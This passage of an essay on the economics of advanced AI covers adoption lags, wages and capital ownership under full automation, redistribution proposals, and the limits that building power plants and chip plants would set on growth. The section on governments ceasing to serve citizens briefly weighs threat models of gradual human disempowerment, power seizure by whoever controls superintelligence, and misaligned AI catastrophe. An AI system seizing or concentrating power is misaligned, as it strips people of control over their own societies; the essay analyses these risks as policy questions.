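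Slow change can be sensible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe existing institutions as an important source of stability, and think that slowing down can give people time to shape a technology's effects. People might reasonably want to watch an AI-run hospital for several years before closing the old one. They could decide sooner if a few towns volunteered to try one first and published the results.

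The speed of change would vary greatly between parts of the economy. Software, design and online services could change within a few years, because new firms can enter easily and customers can switch. Health care and public services might take decades if governments left their present rules alone. The history of steam and electricity is not a reliable guide to how many years either group would take, because those technologies could not help with their own introduction, as a superintelligent AI could.

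### Signs that the lag was shrinking

Narayanan's slides match each stage to a kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure new capabilities, and studies of "uplift" measure how much a product helps its users. Surveys track adoption, while economic indicators show whether society has adapted. The time between a jump in benchmark scores and a jump in the economic indicators therefore roughly measures the whole lag. Researchers could compare this lag across successive generations of AI, ideally by measuring the share of work hours that depend on each new capability rather than the number of people who have tried it.

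A rapid J-curve would be another good sign. If firms in an industry spent a year redesigning their work and productivity rose strongly the next year, reorganisation would no longer be the obstacle it was when factories adopted electricity. If new, largely automated firms gained market share, that would show that competition was bypassing slow incumbents. Fast change among software companies would be weaker evidence, because they already use AI heavily and need few new buildings.

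Health care and air traffic control would be a more demanding test. If hospitals in several countries handed whole areas of work to an AI within two or three years of proof that it was safe, and patients had shorter waits and better health as a result, the argument from safety-critical uses would be much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly without people.

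If we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a 40-year lag like electricity's would put AI's main boost to growth in about 2062. If most industries had a jump in productivity by 2032, like the one in US manufacturing in the 1920s, the lag would be about a quarter as long as electricity's.

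## The view that ownership and power would decide who benefits

Most people get their share of what an economy produces by working for pay. Wages have usually made up 60% to 80% of income in rich countries, and the owners of capital have received the rest. If firms quickly put machines into every job, output could soar while wages shrank to a small part of it. People who hold this view may accept every forecast of fast growth and still doubt whether the gains would reach anyone who owned little and had no power to demand a share.

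### Why a machine's cost limits wages

An employer has no reason to keep paying a person more than a machine would cost to do the same work equally well. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht divides a machine's yearly cost into the interest its owner gives up on the purchase price and the value the machine loses as it wears out and better models appear. His example is a $100,000 robot with interest at 5%, and he thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value in a year. At those rates, the robot costs $5,000 in interest and $30,000 in lost value, or $35,000 a year before electricity and repairs.

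If the robot replaced one worker who earned $50,000, the employer would save $15,000 a year. If it ran day and night and did the work of six labourers, as Davidson and Hadshar assumed, each labourer's work would cost about $5,800 a year. A labourer who now earns $40,000 would have to accept about $5,800 or find work that robots couldn't do as cheaply.

Wages would fall to this level only once factories had built enough robots to bring the rent for one down to cost. Until then, firms would bid against one another for scarce robots, and the rent could stay far above $35,000.

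Lower pay would not necessarily make people poorer either, because goods made by robots would also become cheaper. If pay fell from $40,000 to $5,800 and every price fell by the same 85%, workers could buy as much as before. But rent in a popular city might not fall at all.

### How wages could hold up while labour's share disappeared

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo works out where wages would settle if AI could do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality is probably supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them.

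If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output then becomes:

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Q is total computing power, and A is the output each unit produces. H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), or "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to replace one of those people at the work that is hardest to copy. A person's wage is A × CEU(s), because hiring that person frees enough computing power to produce that much elsewhere.

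Suppose 10 units of computing power can do the work of one worker, and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year. Each of 100 workers then earns $50,000, or $5 million in total. With 1,000 units of computing power, total output is $10 million and the workers receive half. With 99,000 units, output is $500 million and they receive 1%, though each still earns $50,000.

Restrepo's figures indicate how soon this might happen. All the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and he puts a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18, so eight billion brains still have far more computing power than all computers combined. If computers' total power grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent pace for AI chips, it would match the human total in roughly 8 to 13 years. Labour's share could then be at most half, and four years later it would be below 1%. This is only a rough guide, because a machine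 may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they did before AI. The move could not raise total output, because a competitive economy already arranges its work to produce as much as possible. The workers must therefore already earn at least what they would produce in the zone.

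The argument applies to total wages, so some people could still lose. If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If automation is instead limited by the need to invent new algorithms, a skill could suddenly lose its scarcity value.

The argument also depends on labour and computing power being the only scarce inputs. Suppose a farmer without AI grows $60,000 of food a year on land that rents for $10,000. If an automated company offered $70,000 in rent, the farmer could no longer afford the land, though a farmer who owned it would gain. Restrepo accepts that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but much of it might go to landowners. He thinks the danger to wages is limited because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy.

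Scarce inputs like these could make wages collapse. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) mentions a study by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition, depending on the scenario. Restrepo's result is therefore better read as evidence that automation need not impoverish workers than as a forecast that it won't.

Demand for human services could leave workers better off than Restrepo expects. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch, so even a therapist's pay has a limit. Ben Thompson disagrees in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* and, like Jones, expects people to value some work because another person did it. Suppose output grew a hundredfold and people spent only 5% of it on services they insisted on buying from other people. Those workers would earn five times today's total output,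 or about seven and a half times what all workers earn now, even though labour's share would have fallen from two-thirds to 5%.

### What happened to British wages

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual example of workers gaining little while output grew. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of England's workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%, according to Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019). In *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), he finds that the profit rate doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that wages began to keep up with productivity after the middle of the century, too late for almost all labourers who had started work in 1780.

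If both figures used the same prices, workers' share of output would have fallen by about 23% (1.12/1.46 = 0.77). But *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) finds that labour's share changed little. Crafts wrote in the working paper that economists who want an example of technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". He agrees that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output, but their wages grew about as fast as productivity when measured against the prices of the goods they made. A weaver's pay could keep up with the value of his cloth while he spent a larger share of that pay on bread and rent. For Allen's figures to fit with a constant labour share, the things workers bought must have become about 30% more expensive relative to the things they produced.

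Crafts's objection weakens the case that owners took the workers' share, but it doesn't show that the workers were any better off. It also suggests that people could miss out on abundance because the things they most need stay expensive.

Wages recovered after 1840. According to *Engels' pause*, the owners saved from their growing incomes, and their investment made the economy grow. More machines then required more people to run them. If machines ran themselves, that reason for wages to rise would disappear, so the recovery is a poor guide to what would follow full automation.

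### When income depends on what people own

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel say he was probably wrong about the past. Machines needed workers to operate them, so as owners accumulated machines, returns fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel think Piketty will probably be right once robots can replace workers.

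Income would then depend on wealth, which is distributed much more unequally than income is now. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Many poorer families have most of their savings in a house, which can't be used to make robots.

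If 100 households had a total income of $10 million, all of it from shares distributed in this way, the richest household would receive $5.4 million and the poorest 50 would average $2,000 each. Total income would have to grow fiftyfold before the poorest 50 averaged $100,000.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing because some owners save more than others and because large investors can buy into fast-growing companies before they go public. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

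They are also pessimistic about poor countries, which have been able to catch up by giving modern equipment to underused workers. If machines could run without workers, poor countries would lose this advantage. A country with valuable minerals might still do well, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

Albrecht replies that capital's share could rise a long way without reaching 100%. Reaching 100% would require machines to earn enough to cover their loss of value and persuade people to keep saving, however many machines there already were. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% forever. Binder's main growth rate of 0.59 a year already allows for wear, so returns would probably be high enough at first, but they might not be in an economy a thousand times larger that was short of land or energy. Even so, a capital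 share of 70% or 80%, which Albrecht considers possible, would be a drastic change for people who live on wages.

Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone already had everything they wanted. Competition would probably make robot-made goods very cheap but not free, so someone with no income would still need an owner or a government to pay for them.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel take property rights for granted. He doubts that any society would respect one family's claim to a galaxy indefinitely. A democracy would probably redistribute such a fortune, and a less democratic government might simply take it. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that compound today's fortunes for a century, and it makes control of the state more important than how many shares anyone owns.

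### Why governments might stop serving citizens

Governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and unhappy workers can strike. In *Position*, a conference paper on "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit et al. (2025) argue that AI could remove many of these reasons without anyone planning a coup. A state that got most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens prosperous. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make them even richer. Kulveit and his colleagues fear that the loss of human influence would become effectively irreversible.

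As a comparison, *When capital buys intelligence* notes that Equatorial Guinea's oil money has barely reached most of its people, whereas Norway's has paid for generous public services. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that a government can keep serving people whose taxes it doesn't need if citizens have secure control over it before the money arrives.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that ordinary people's influence comes mainly from the taxes they pay, since that influence is already limited. He thinks their threat to stop working matters more, but it would no longer be effective once nobody needed their work.

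Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do serious damage, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government might also respond by treating its own population as a danger. His reply is convincing, and few people would want to live in a democracy that depended on such threats.

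Alignment would rule out some of the ways people could lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs served their owners faithfully, the income from AI would still go to people, and truthful AI advisers could warn leaders who were about to lose control. Its rough guess is that humanity as a whole losing power despite alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power in a small group or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that a gradual process would give people time to respond.

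That last argument works better for company heads and ministers than for everyone else. Citizens could see their influence shrinking and still be unable to stop it, because their bargaining power would be weakest by the time the problem was obvious. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption, that technology keeps advancing while society decays around it. A state that could no longer keep order might also struggle to keep its chip plants running, which could slow the process or give citizens a chance to reverse it.

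### What would stay scarce

Some things would remain scarce no matter how much factories produced. Ruan lists land, human attention and positional goods among them. A positional good, such as a front-row seat or a place at the most admired school, is valuable partly because other people don't have it.

Suppose a beach has room for ten houses and a thousand families want one. If every family becomes ten times richer, they can all bid ten times as much, and the same ten families end up on the beach. If only the owners of AI companies become richer, they can outbid families who already live there. Faster growth then makes the problem worse by widening the gap in what people can offer.

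Land in general is less scarce than this suggests. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a median US house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People pay for a city address mainly to be near jobs and other people. Aligned AI could make distance matter less through faster transport, or help architects fit more homes onto the same street, but it could not duplicate a particular view.

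Thompson thinks social media has worsened rivalry over status by letting people compare themselves with the richest people in the world instead of with their neighbours. More free time might help if it let people join more choirs, clubs and sports leagues, since each has its own ranking and someone ordinary in one can do well in another.

### How people could share the gains

The proposals differ mainly in whether they discourage investment and whether they change who owns the machines.

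| Proposal | Effect on investment | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital or its income | Discourages it | Can spread ownership if the state gives people assets |
| Flat tax on consumption | Little effect | Leaves machines with the same owners |
| Tax on land | Little effect | Leaves machines with the same owners |
| Tax on large inheritances | Discourages it less than taxing living owners | Spreads wealth as owners die |
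| Public ownership of AI firms or computers | Depends on how the state pays for it | Gives control to the state, or to citizens if they hold the shares |
| Cash payments | Depends on the tax that pays for them | None unless people save the money |

Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive tax on capital. Albrecht objects that workers would bear much of the cost as long as production still required their labour. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the state takes half of the return, machines have to earn 10% before tax. Firms would build fewer machines until returns rose to that level, and workers with fewer machines would produce and earn less.

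In a fully automated economy, the main drawback of taxing capital income would be slower growth. Under the Ramsey saving rule that Binder uses, a tax at rate τ changes the growth rate to ((1 − τ)r − ρ)/η. If r is 0.59, ρ is 0.03 and η is 1.5, output grows at 0.37 a year without the tax and doubles in just under two years. A 10% tax would raise the doubling time to about 2.1 years, and a 50% tax would raise it to nearly four. After a decade, the economy would be about 42 times its original size with no tax, 28 times with a 10% tax and 6 times with a 50% tax. A low tax would therefore raise a great deal of money while slowing growth moderately, but a tax high enough to prevent extreme inequality could slow growth severely.

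Owners could also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel give an example of an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If returns are 5% and all new investment goes to the other country, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the first country after about a decade. If returns are 100%, this takes less than a year. Preventing it would require international agreement. But even a worldwide tax couldn't stop people from spending their money instead of investing it.

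**Taxes on consumption and land.** A flat tax on consumption takes the same share whether people spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. But it leaves huge fortunes intact for as long as their owners keep investing, and the owners can still use that wealth to buy political influence. Land is a good thing to tax because owners can't hide it or move it overseas, but it is hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system. Taxes on land and other natural resources also can't raise more than those resources earn, or nobody would want to own them. Those earnings are about 5% of income, or more if urban land is included.

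Around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they didn't live long enough to spend, according to research that Trammell and Patel cite. Taxing inheritances would therefore do less to discourage saving than taxing people while they are alive. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that an inheritance tax would raise little if medicine kept the rich alive indefinitely.

Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. Trammell and Patel describe a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, which governments would regulate like utilities. Small investors could then buy shares, but 42% of Americans own none and many could not afford them, so the state would have to give shares away.

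A government that owned the computers itself could pay every citizen a dividend. It would also have a huge income that didn't depend on those citizens, the situation Kulveit and his colleagues fear. Shares in each person's own name would be harder for the government to take back. But people might sell them in a bad year and have nothing to live on afterwards, so Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people could spend such assets.

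A universal cash income is the simplest remedy and could start quickly. But a later government could cut it, and recipients who owned nothing would have little leverage to resist. Some of the money would also go to landlords if everyone used it to bid for the same homes. Building more homes would help more with that than raising the payments.

### How small a share could end poverty

Optimists reply that redistribution need not be perfect if the economy becomes rich enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible future in which everyone could live in a way that today's billionaires would envy, though it also warns that whoever controls superintelligence might seize power. Mowshowitz has doubts about the whole scenario but agrees that a very small tax could support everyone if a government could enforce it.

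Arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the world has eight billion people and produces $120 trillion of goods and services a year, or $15,000 per person. Giving everyone $3 a day, about the usual threshold for extreme poverty, would cost $8.8 trillion a year. Giving everyone $15,000 a year would cost $120 trillion. The table shows each cost as a share of world output at today's prices.

| World output | $3 a day for everyone | $15,000 a year for everyone |
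|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 7.3% | 100% |
| Ten times larger | 0.7% | 10% |
| A hundred times larger | 0.07% | 1% |

If output doubled every 2.2 years, as in Binder's estimate with household consumption included, it would grow tenfold in about seven years. At the 3.1% growth forecast for 2026, that would take about 75 years. The optimists' reply therefore depends on fast growth as well as generosity. The extra output would also have to include food, homes and medicine, not just machine tools.

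The world could already afford to lift everyone out of extreme poverty. Even a payment to every person on Earth would cost only 7.3% of output, and payments to the poor alone would cost far less. Extreme poverty persists anyway, so a lack of output cannot fully explain it. Growth would make helping much cheaper, but it would not give owners a new reason to help, and automation might remove a reason they have now.

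Voters in a country with a large AI industry could pass a modest tax while they still had the power to enforce it, and the revenue might support everyone there. Most of the world's poorest people live in other countries and cannot vote for the tax, so they would depend on foreign aid, shares in foreign companies or an agreement between governments.

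## How fast factories, power plants and chip plants can be built

A small tax on a much larger economy could end extreme poverty, but the economy would have to grow first. A new factory adds nothing to output until it opens. People who expect output to double every year usually assume that automated builders could finish factories within months, while many sceptics point out that power plants and chip plants take years to build.

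### How a construction lag slows compound growth

Suppose that each dollar's worth of installed equipment makes a dollars' worth of new equipment a year, after replacing what has worn out. If new equipment started work immediately, the stock would grow at the rate a. A construction lag, T, is the time between committing resources to new plant and getting output from it. With a lag, the equipment that starts work today is the equipment that the economy produced T years ago, when it was smaller. If K(t) is the stock at time t:

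dK/dt = aK(t − T)

An economy that grows at a steady rate g was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT) at that earlier time, so:

g = a × e^(−gT)

A reasonable value for *a* is Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year, which accounts for the cost of robots and computing but not for lags. The table gives the equation's solutions for several lags, both with this value and with machines twice as productive.

| Lag | Growth rate, a = 0.79 | Doubling time | Growth rate, a = 1.58 | Gain from better machines |
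|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.58 | 100% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.97 | 65% |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 0.54 | 44% |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 0.32 | 34% |

Better machines raise growth much less when lags are long. With a five-year lag, machines ten times as productive would raise growth only to 0.54. Halving the lag to two and a half years would raise growth to 0.34, a slightly larger gain than from doubling the machines' productivity. This is because the equation can be rearranged as g = ln(a/g)/T, where productivity (a) appears only inside the logarithm and the lag (T) divides the whole expression.

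Long lags cost investors little today because the economy grows slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a two-year wait when capital costs 5% a year, which adds about 10% to a factory's effective cost. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.37 a year, the same wait would more than double that cost.

The lag is also only about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually and the average beam or pump sits idle for only part of the project. A two-year lag therefore corresponds to a four-year build. Machines are also often delivered faster than buildings are built. When Binder applies a two-year lag to structures and none to equipment, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.49, a smaller drop than in the table, because structures are only about half of the capital.

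Construction time alone can't explain a forecast that the economy will take decades to double. For the doubling time to stay at 20 years, projects would have to take about 90 years to build. Even if every project took five years and owners reinvested only half of output, the economy would double about every four years. Much slower growth would require another cause, such as tasks that remain unautomated, a shortage of some essential machine or a refusal to allow construction.

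Lags slow growth more at the start, while the economy still has the wrong mix of industries. In Binder's model of the transition, with half of output invested, energy production takes 2.6 years to double for the first time with no lag, and 5.8 years with a one-year lag. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save a few months at most, because most of them are already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing.

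### Waiting for equipment

The years between deciding to build a power plant and switching it on include time spent waiting for equipment, getting approval and building. Pouring concrete and installing machines faster would shorten only the building time.

Buyers of gas turbines now wait years for delivery. In July 2026, the US manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Siemens had taken 15 gigawatts of new orders in one quarter, and its customers faced waits of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

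To clear a backlog of 70 gigawatts in three years, the company must deliver about 23 gigawatts a year. Doubling its output would clear the backlog in half the time, even if each turbine took as long to make as before, so the wait is due to limited capacity. But orders of 15 gigawatts a quarter add up to 60 gigawatts a year, and at that pace the queue would keep growing even if output doubled.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market, as Sonal Patel (2026) reported in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Siemens also plans to increase its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030, or about 11% a year. But demand is growing faster. GE Vernova's third-quarter orders rose 96% and its total backlog grew by $20 billion in three months, according to a German market report,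 *GE Vernova* (2026), though these figures cover all its businesses.

Binder estimates that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, although customers can wait years for one. He counts only production time in his growth calculation and leaves out such queues. This makes sense for a mature automated economy, where the transformer industry would grow along with everything else. In the first few years, however, the supply of transformers would limit how many power plants could open until someone built more transformer factories.

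A new power plant also needs a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US project that opened in 2023 had requested its connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects that opened in 2008. Projects spend part of this wait in a queue while engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the extra power, and the engineers may have to repeat a study when another project drops out. The rest of the wait is for approval and the building of new lines. An AI could do the studies in hours, but new lines would still be needed wherever the existing ones could not safely carry the extra power.

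### How fast builders have worked

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, using human workers and ordinary materials. Most factories take one to two years, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, so Tesla was roughly two to four times as fast as usual. This is good evidence that factories usually take longer to build than physics requires, but weaker evidence about how quickly the world could build a thousand of them at once, because they would compete for the same cranes, steel and experienced crews.

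Binder thinks robots working day and night could cut the time needed to build large structures to between three and six months. In a more detailed calculation, he gives each industry its own lag, removes all approval time and assumes the fastest building times anyone has demonstrated. Growth then falls only from 0.79 to 0.68. But an aligned AI could not remove approval time by itself, so this figure also depends on governments making faster decisions.

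Builders have a strong financial reason to hurry. Duke's *Not Your Grandfather’s Data Center* cites an estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre earns $29 million a day, so finishing six months early or late can change revenue by more than $2 billion. Yet companies still negotiate contracts, divide risks and hire staff in ways that suit slower projects. The article describes the resulting delays as partly a coordination problem, which a superintelligence should be good at solving. It could keep one schedule for hundreds of contractors and update it whenever a delivery was late, though the contractors would still have to agree on who paid for the delay.

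### Steps that have a minimum time

Binder lists several steps that he expects even a very capable AI to wait for. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength because it hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water. Workers must dry and heat a furnace's heat-resistant lining slowly, because trapped steam can crack it. Many chemical plants use catalysts, which speed up reactions, and operators may need days to heat and treat a new catalyst before it works properly. Factories that make medicines from living cells must wait 30 to 60 days for the cells to grow.

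These physical limits apply only to particular processes. Instead of pouring a floor on site, a builder can use steel or concrete panels cast in advance at a factory. Binder allows two weeks for the panels to harden, which doesn't delay the project if they are ready before the foundations are. A superintelligence might also find a cement that hardens faster. Most of these waits fit within a build of three to six months, so on their own they don't prevent a doubling time of about a year.

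Even at their fastest, chip plants would take much longer. When a new plant opens, many of its chips are defective, and engineers spend one to two years raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Chips are made on silicon wafers, which go through thousands of steps and can take months to finish. A change in one step may cause a fault hundreds of steps later. An AI could analyse the faults in one batch almost immediately but would then have to wait for the next batch.

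### Whether chips would be the tightest limit

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung plant in the United States, makes the most detailed case that chip production would stay slow. It estimates that a leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that such a plant needs to print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. ASML makes about 65 a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation.

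The engineer asks what would happen if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Leading-edge chip capacity, which is now growing by about 14% a year, would grow by about 17% or 18% a year over the next two to three years. At that rate, it would double in a little over four years instead of about five. Adding humanoid robots would make little difference, because machines already do nearly everything in these plants except maintenance and repairs, and companies can train entry-level technicians in 8 to 10 weeks.

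The engineer is fairly confident about the bottlenecks but describes the growth figures as a guess. The figures are low partly because the period is so short that a plant started on the first day might not open before it ended. The article also discusses robots mainly as workers in chip plants and on their building sites. Robots could make a bigger difference by building and staffing more factories for the lenses, lasers and other parts that ASML needs.

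Binder doubts that chips would hold back the rest of the economy. In a reply to a reader, he argued that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that his tables might not show a shortage within a larger industry.

His reply works best for an economy that is already growing steadily. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy would become almost six times larger in the three years it takes to build a chip plant. Planners would have to start enough plants to supply that larger economy, which they could afford if chips were a small share of spending. When the growth began, though, nobody would have started the necessary plants three years earlier, and extra money could not buy EUV machines that ASML had not made.

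How much chip production would limit automation depends on how many chips a digital worker needs. On Binder's central estimates, one server with eight AI chips would replace about 130 workers. A billion digital workers would then need about 62 million chips, in servers and data centres costing about $3.3 trillion, or less than 3% of one year's world output. If each digital worker needed a hundred times as much computing, the world would need more than six billion chips, and production might limit automation for many years. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expects AI to become more efficient before long.

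Better designs could also get more computing out of the same factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the present approach, and about a millionfold before reaching the minimum energy that physics allows for ordinary computing. Bringing a new design into an existing plant and making enough of the new chips takes many months, while building a new plant takes years. Forethought therefore expects AI to improve software first, chip designs second and the number of chip plants last. In its gradual scenario, AI needs all three to accelerate its own progress, which starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and later becomes extremely fast.

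Some evidence already suggests that higher spending on chips does not quickly produce more of them. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that higher prices have become the main source of growth in the chip market, which is growing by only 11% a year in constant dollars. It attributes the price rise partly to a shortage and partly to changes in the industry's structure.

Energy may be scarcer than chips for now. According to a Stanford course page that uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI, chip production is growing 45% a year and energy capacity 15%, and energy is the current bottleneck for AI computing. If both rates continued for five years, chip production would grow more than sixfold while energy capacity doubled. But growth rates alone do not show which input is scarcest, and chips would become the tighter limit if power plants were easier to build quickly than chip plants.

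### A slower route to the same explosion

The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a scenario in which slow chip production is followed by fast growth. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that can train its own successors. The AI in this scenario can learn any skill but needs weeks or months of training for each one. Computing power grows more slowly after about 2032 because there are too few EUV machines and skilled workers.

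The scenario has four stages:

- Between 2028 and 2032, AI learns to build its next version without human help.
- Within two to three years of that, it makes robots useful for nearly all physical work.
- Over the next three to five years, existing industry converts to making robots. By 2034 to 2039, the automated robot industry can support as much chip production as human industry can.
- The robot industry then doubles every year. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times larger, so by 2044 to 2050 it can produce computing power about a thousand times faster.

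The writer means these dates as a late limit and gives a 50% chance that a much faster takeoff happens by 2032. The scenario also starts with AI weaker than a superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could make robots useful sooner, but it would still have to convert the factories. If the conversion took three to five years and industry then doubled every year for ten years, it would be about a thousand times larger after 13 to 15 years. If each doubling took two years, that growth would take 23 to 25 years, including the conversion.

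The estimate for the conversion is based on the size of the car industry and how quickly companies expanded AI data centres after ChatGPT. Several readers objected that investors would not wait until robots were profitable, since they had already spent enormous sums on AI computing in the hope of future returns. Early investment could bring the conversion forward by several years. It would speed up the production of EUV machines less, because customers already want more of them than ASML can make.

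Readers also argued that new generations of chips would keep raising computing power. The writer replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that each new generation needs more EUV steps per wafer. If that is right, a superintelligence would have to find better chip designs that don't depend on smaller transistors, or a different way to print them.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots can now do some jobs that need dexterity. In August 2026, Binder wrote that they could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Developers train such systems on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Folding laundry and assembling boxes are much simpler than repairing a machine tool, which robots would have to do in a fully automated factory.

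General-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and hobbyists have connected them to homemade robots. A factory robot would need these models for high-level control, such as deciding what to do next, and the systems trained on human operators for fine movements.

Robot hands may not need to be as good as human ones. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers could also attach a tool directly to a robot's arm, so the robot would not need to hold it.

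Few humanoids do ordinary jobs yet. According to a reader's comment on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* that cites the Financial Times, China's share of humanoid sales was about 85%, and about three-quarters of Chinese demand came from education and research. Some of these buyers are government-backed training centres that sell data back to the robots' makers.

Production of robots could grow quickly if companies found them useful. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Production of established kinds of robot has doubled in 10 to 16 months. In Binder's own model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation becomes possible and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year if factories run day and night. The number of robots in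 the world last took six years to double, so either forecast would mean much faster growth.

Ten million robots working around the clock would supply about as many hours as 44 million people, or a little over 1% of the world's workers. They would therefore add little to total output at first, but could speed up growth if their owners used them to build more robots and machine tools.

### What aligned AI could shorten

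Aligned AI would probably save the most time through better planning. It could find every part a project needed, order the ones that take longest to arrive first, and redesign the building around parts that were available. It could also standardise designs, so that a turbine meant for a delayed project could be used in another. Today's tools already do some of this. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that AI-generated construction schedules could bring a new chip plant into production two months sooner, which is 4% to 8% of a two- to four-year build. A superintelligence should save more time, particularly if it also controlled robots on the site.

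Building ordinary factories faster would speed up growth only modestly. If the typical build fell from 18 months to six, the lag would fall from nine months to three. In the simple equation, the growth rate would rise from 0.53 to 0.67 a year, and the doubling time would fall from about 16 months to about 12. Most of the possible gain would come from speeding up the construction of chip plants, power plants and the factories that supply them.

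Aligned AI couldn't legitimately take another customer's place in the queue for turbines without permission, but it could help customers trade places so that the projects that most needed a turbine got one first. It could also help a manufacturer expand. A company that builds a factory during a boom risks having no orders when it opens, and customers could reduce that risk by committing to buy turbines several years ahead.

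ASML's output would be a particularly good test of how much AI can speed up manufacturing, because its supply chain is one of the most complicated in the world. The Samsung engineer would expect a much larger speedup if ASML went from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That is a growth rate of at least 0.56 a year, close to Binder's main figure of 0.59 for a whole automated economy. If several years of heavy investment and capable robots raised ASML's output by only 20% a year, chips would probably limit growth for much longer than Binder expects.

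Developers could also publish the dates when they ordered equipment, applied for permits, broke ground and reached full production. If most of the delay came before construction started, more factories for scarce equipment and faster decisions would help more than construction robots. For chip plants, the most useful figure would be the time from the first wafer to a normal yield. A fall from one or two years to a few months would show that AI could learn from far fewer batches than human engineers need.

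## Whether energy and raw materials would run short

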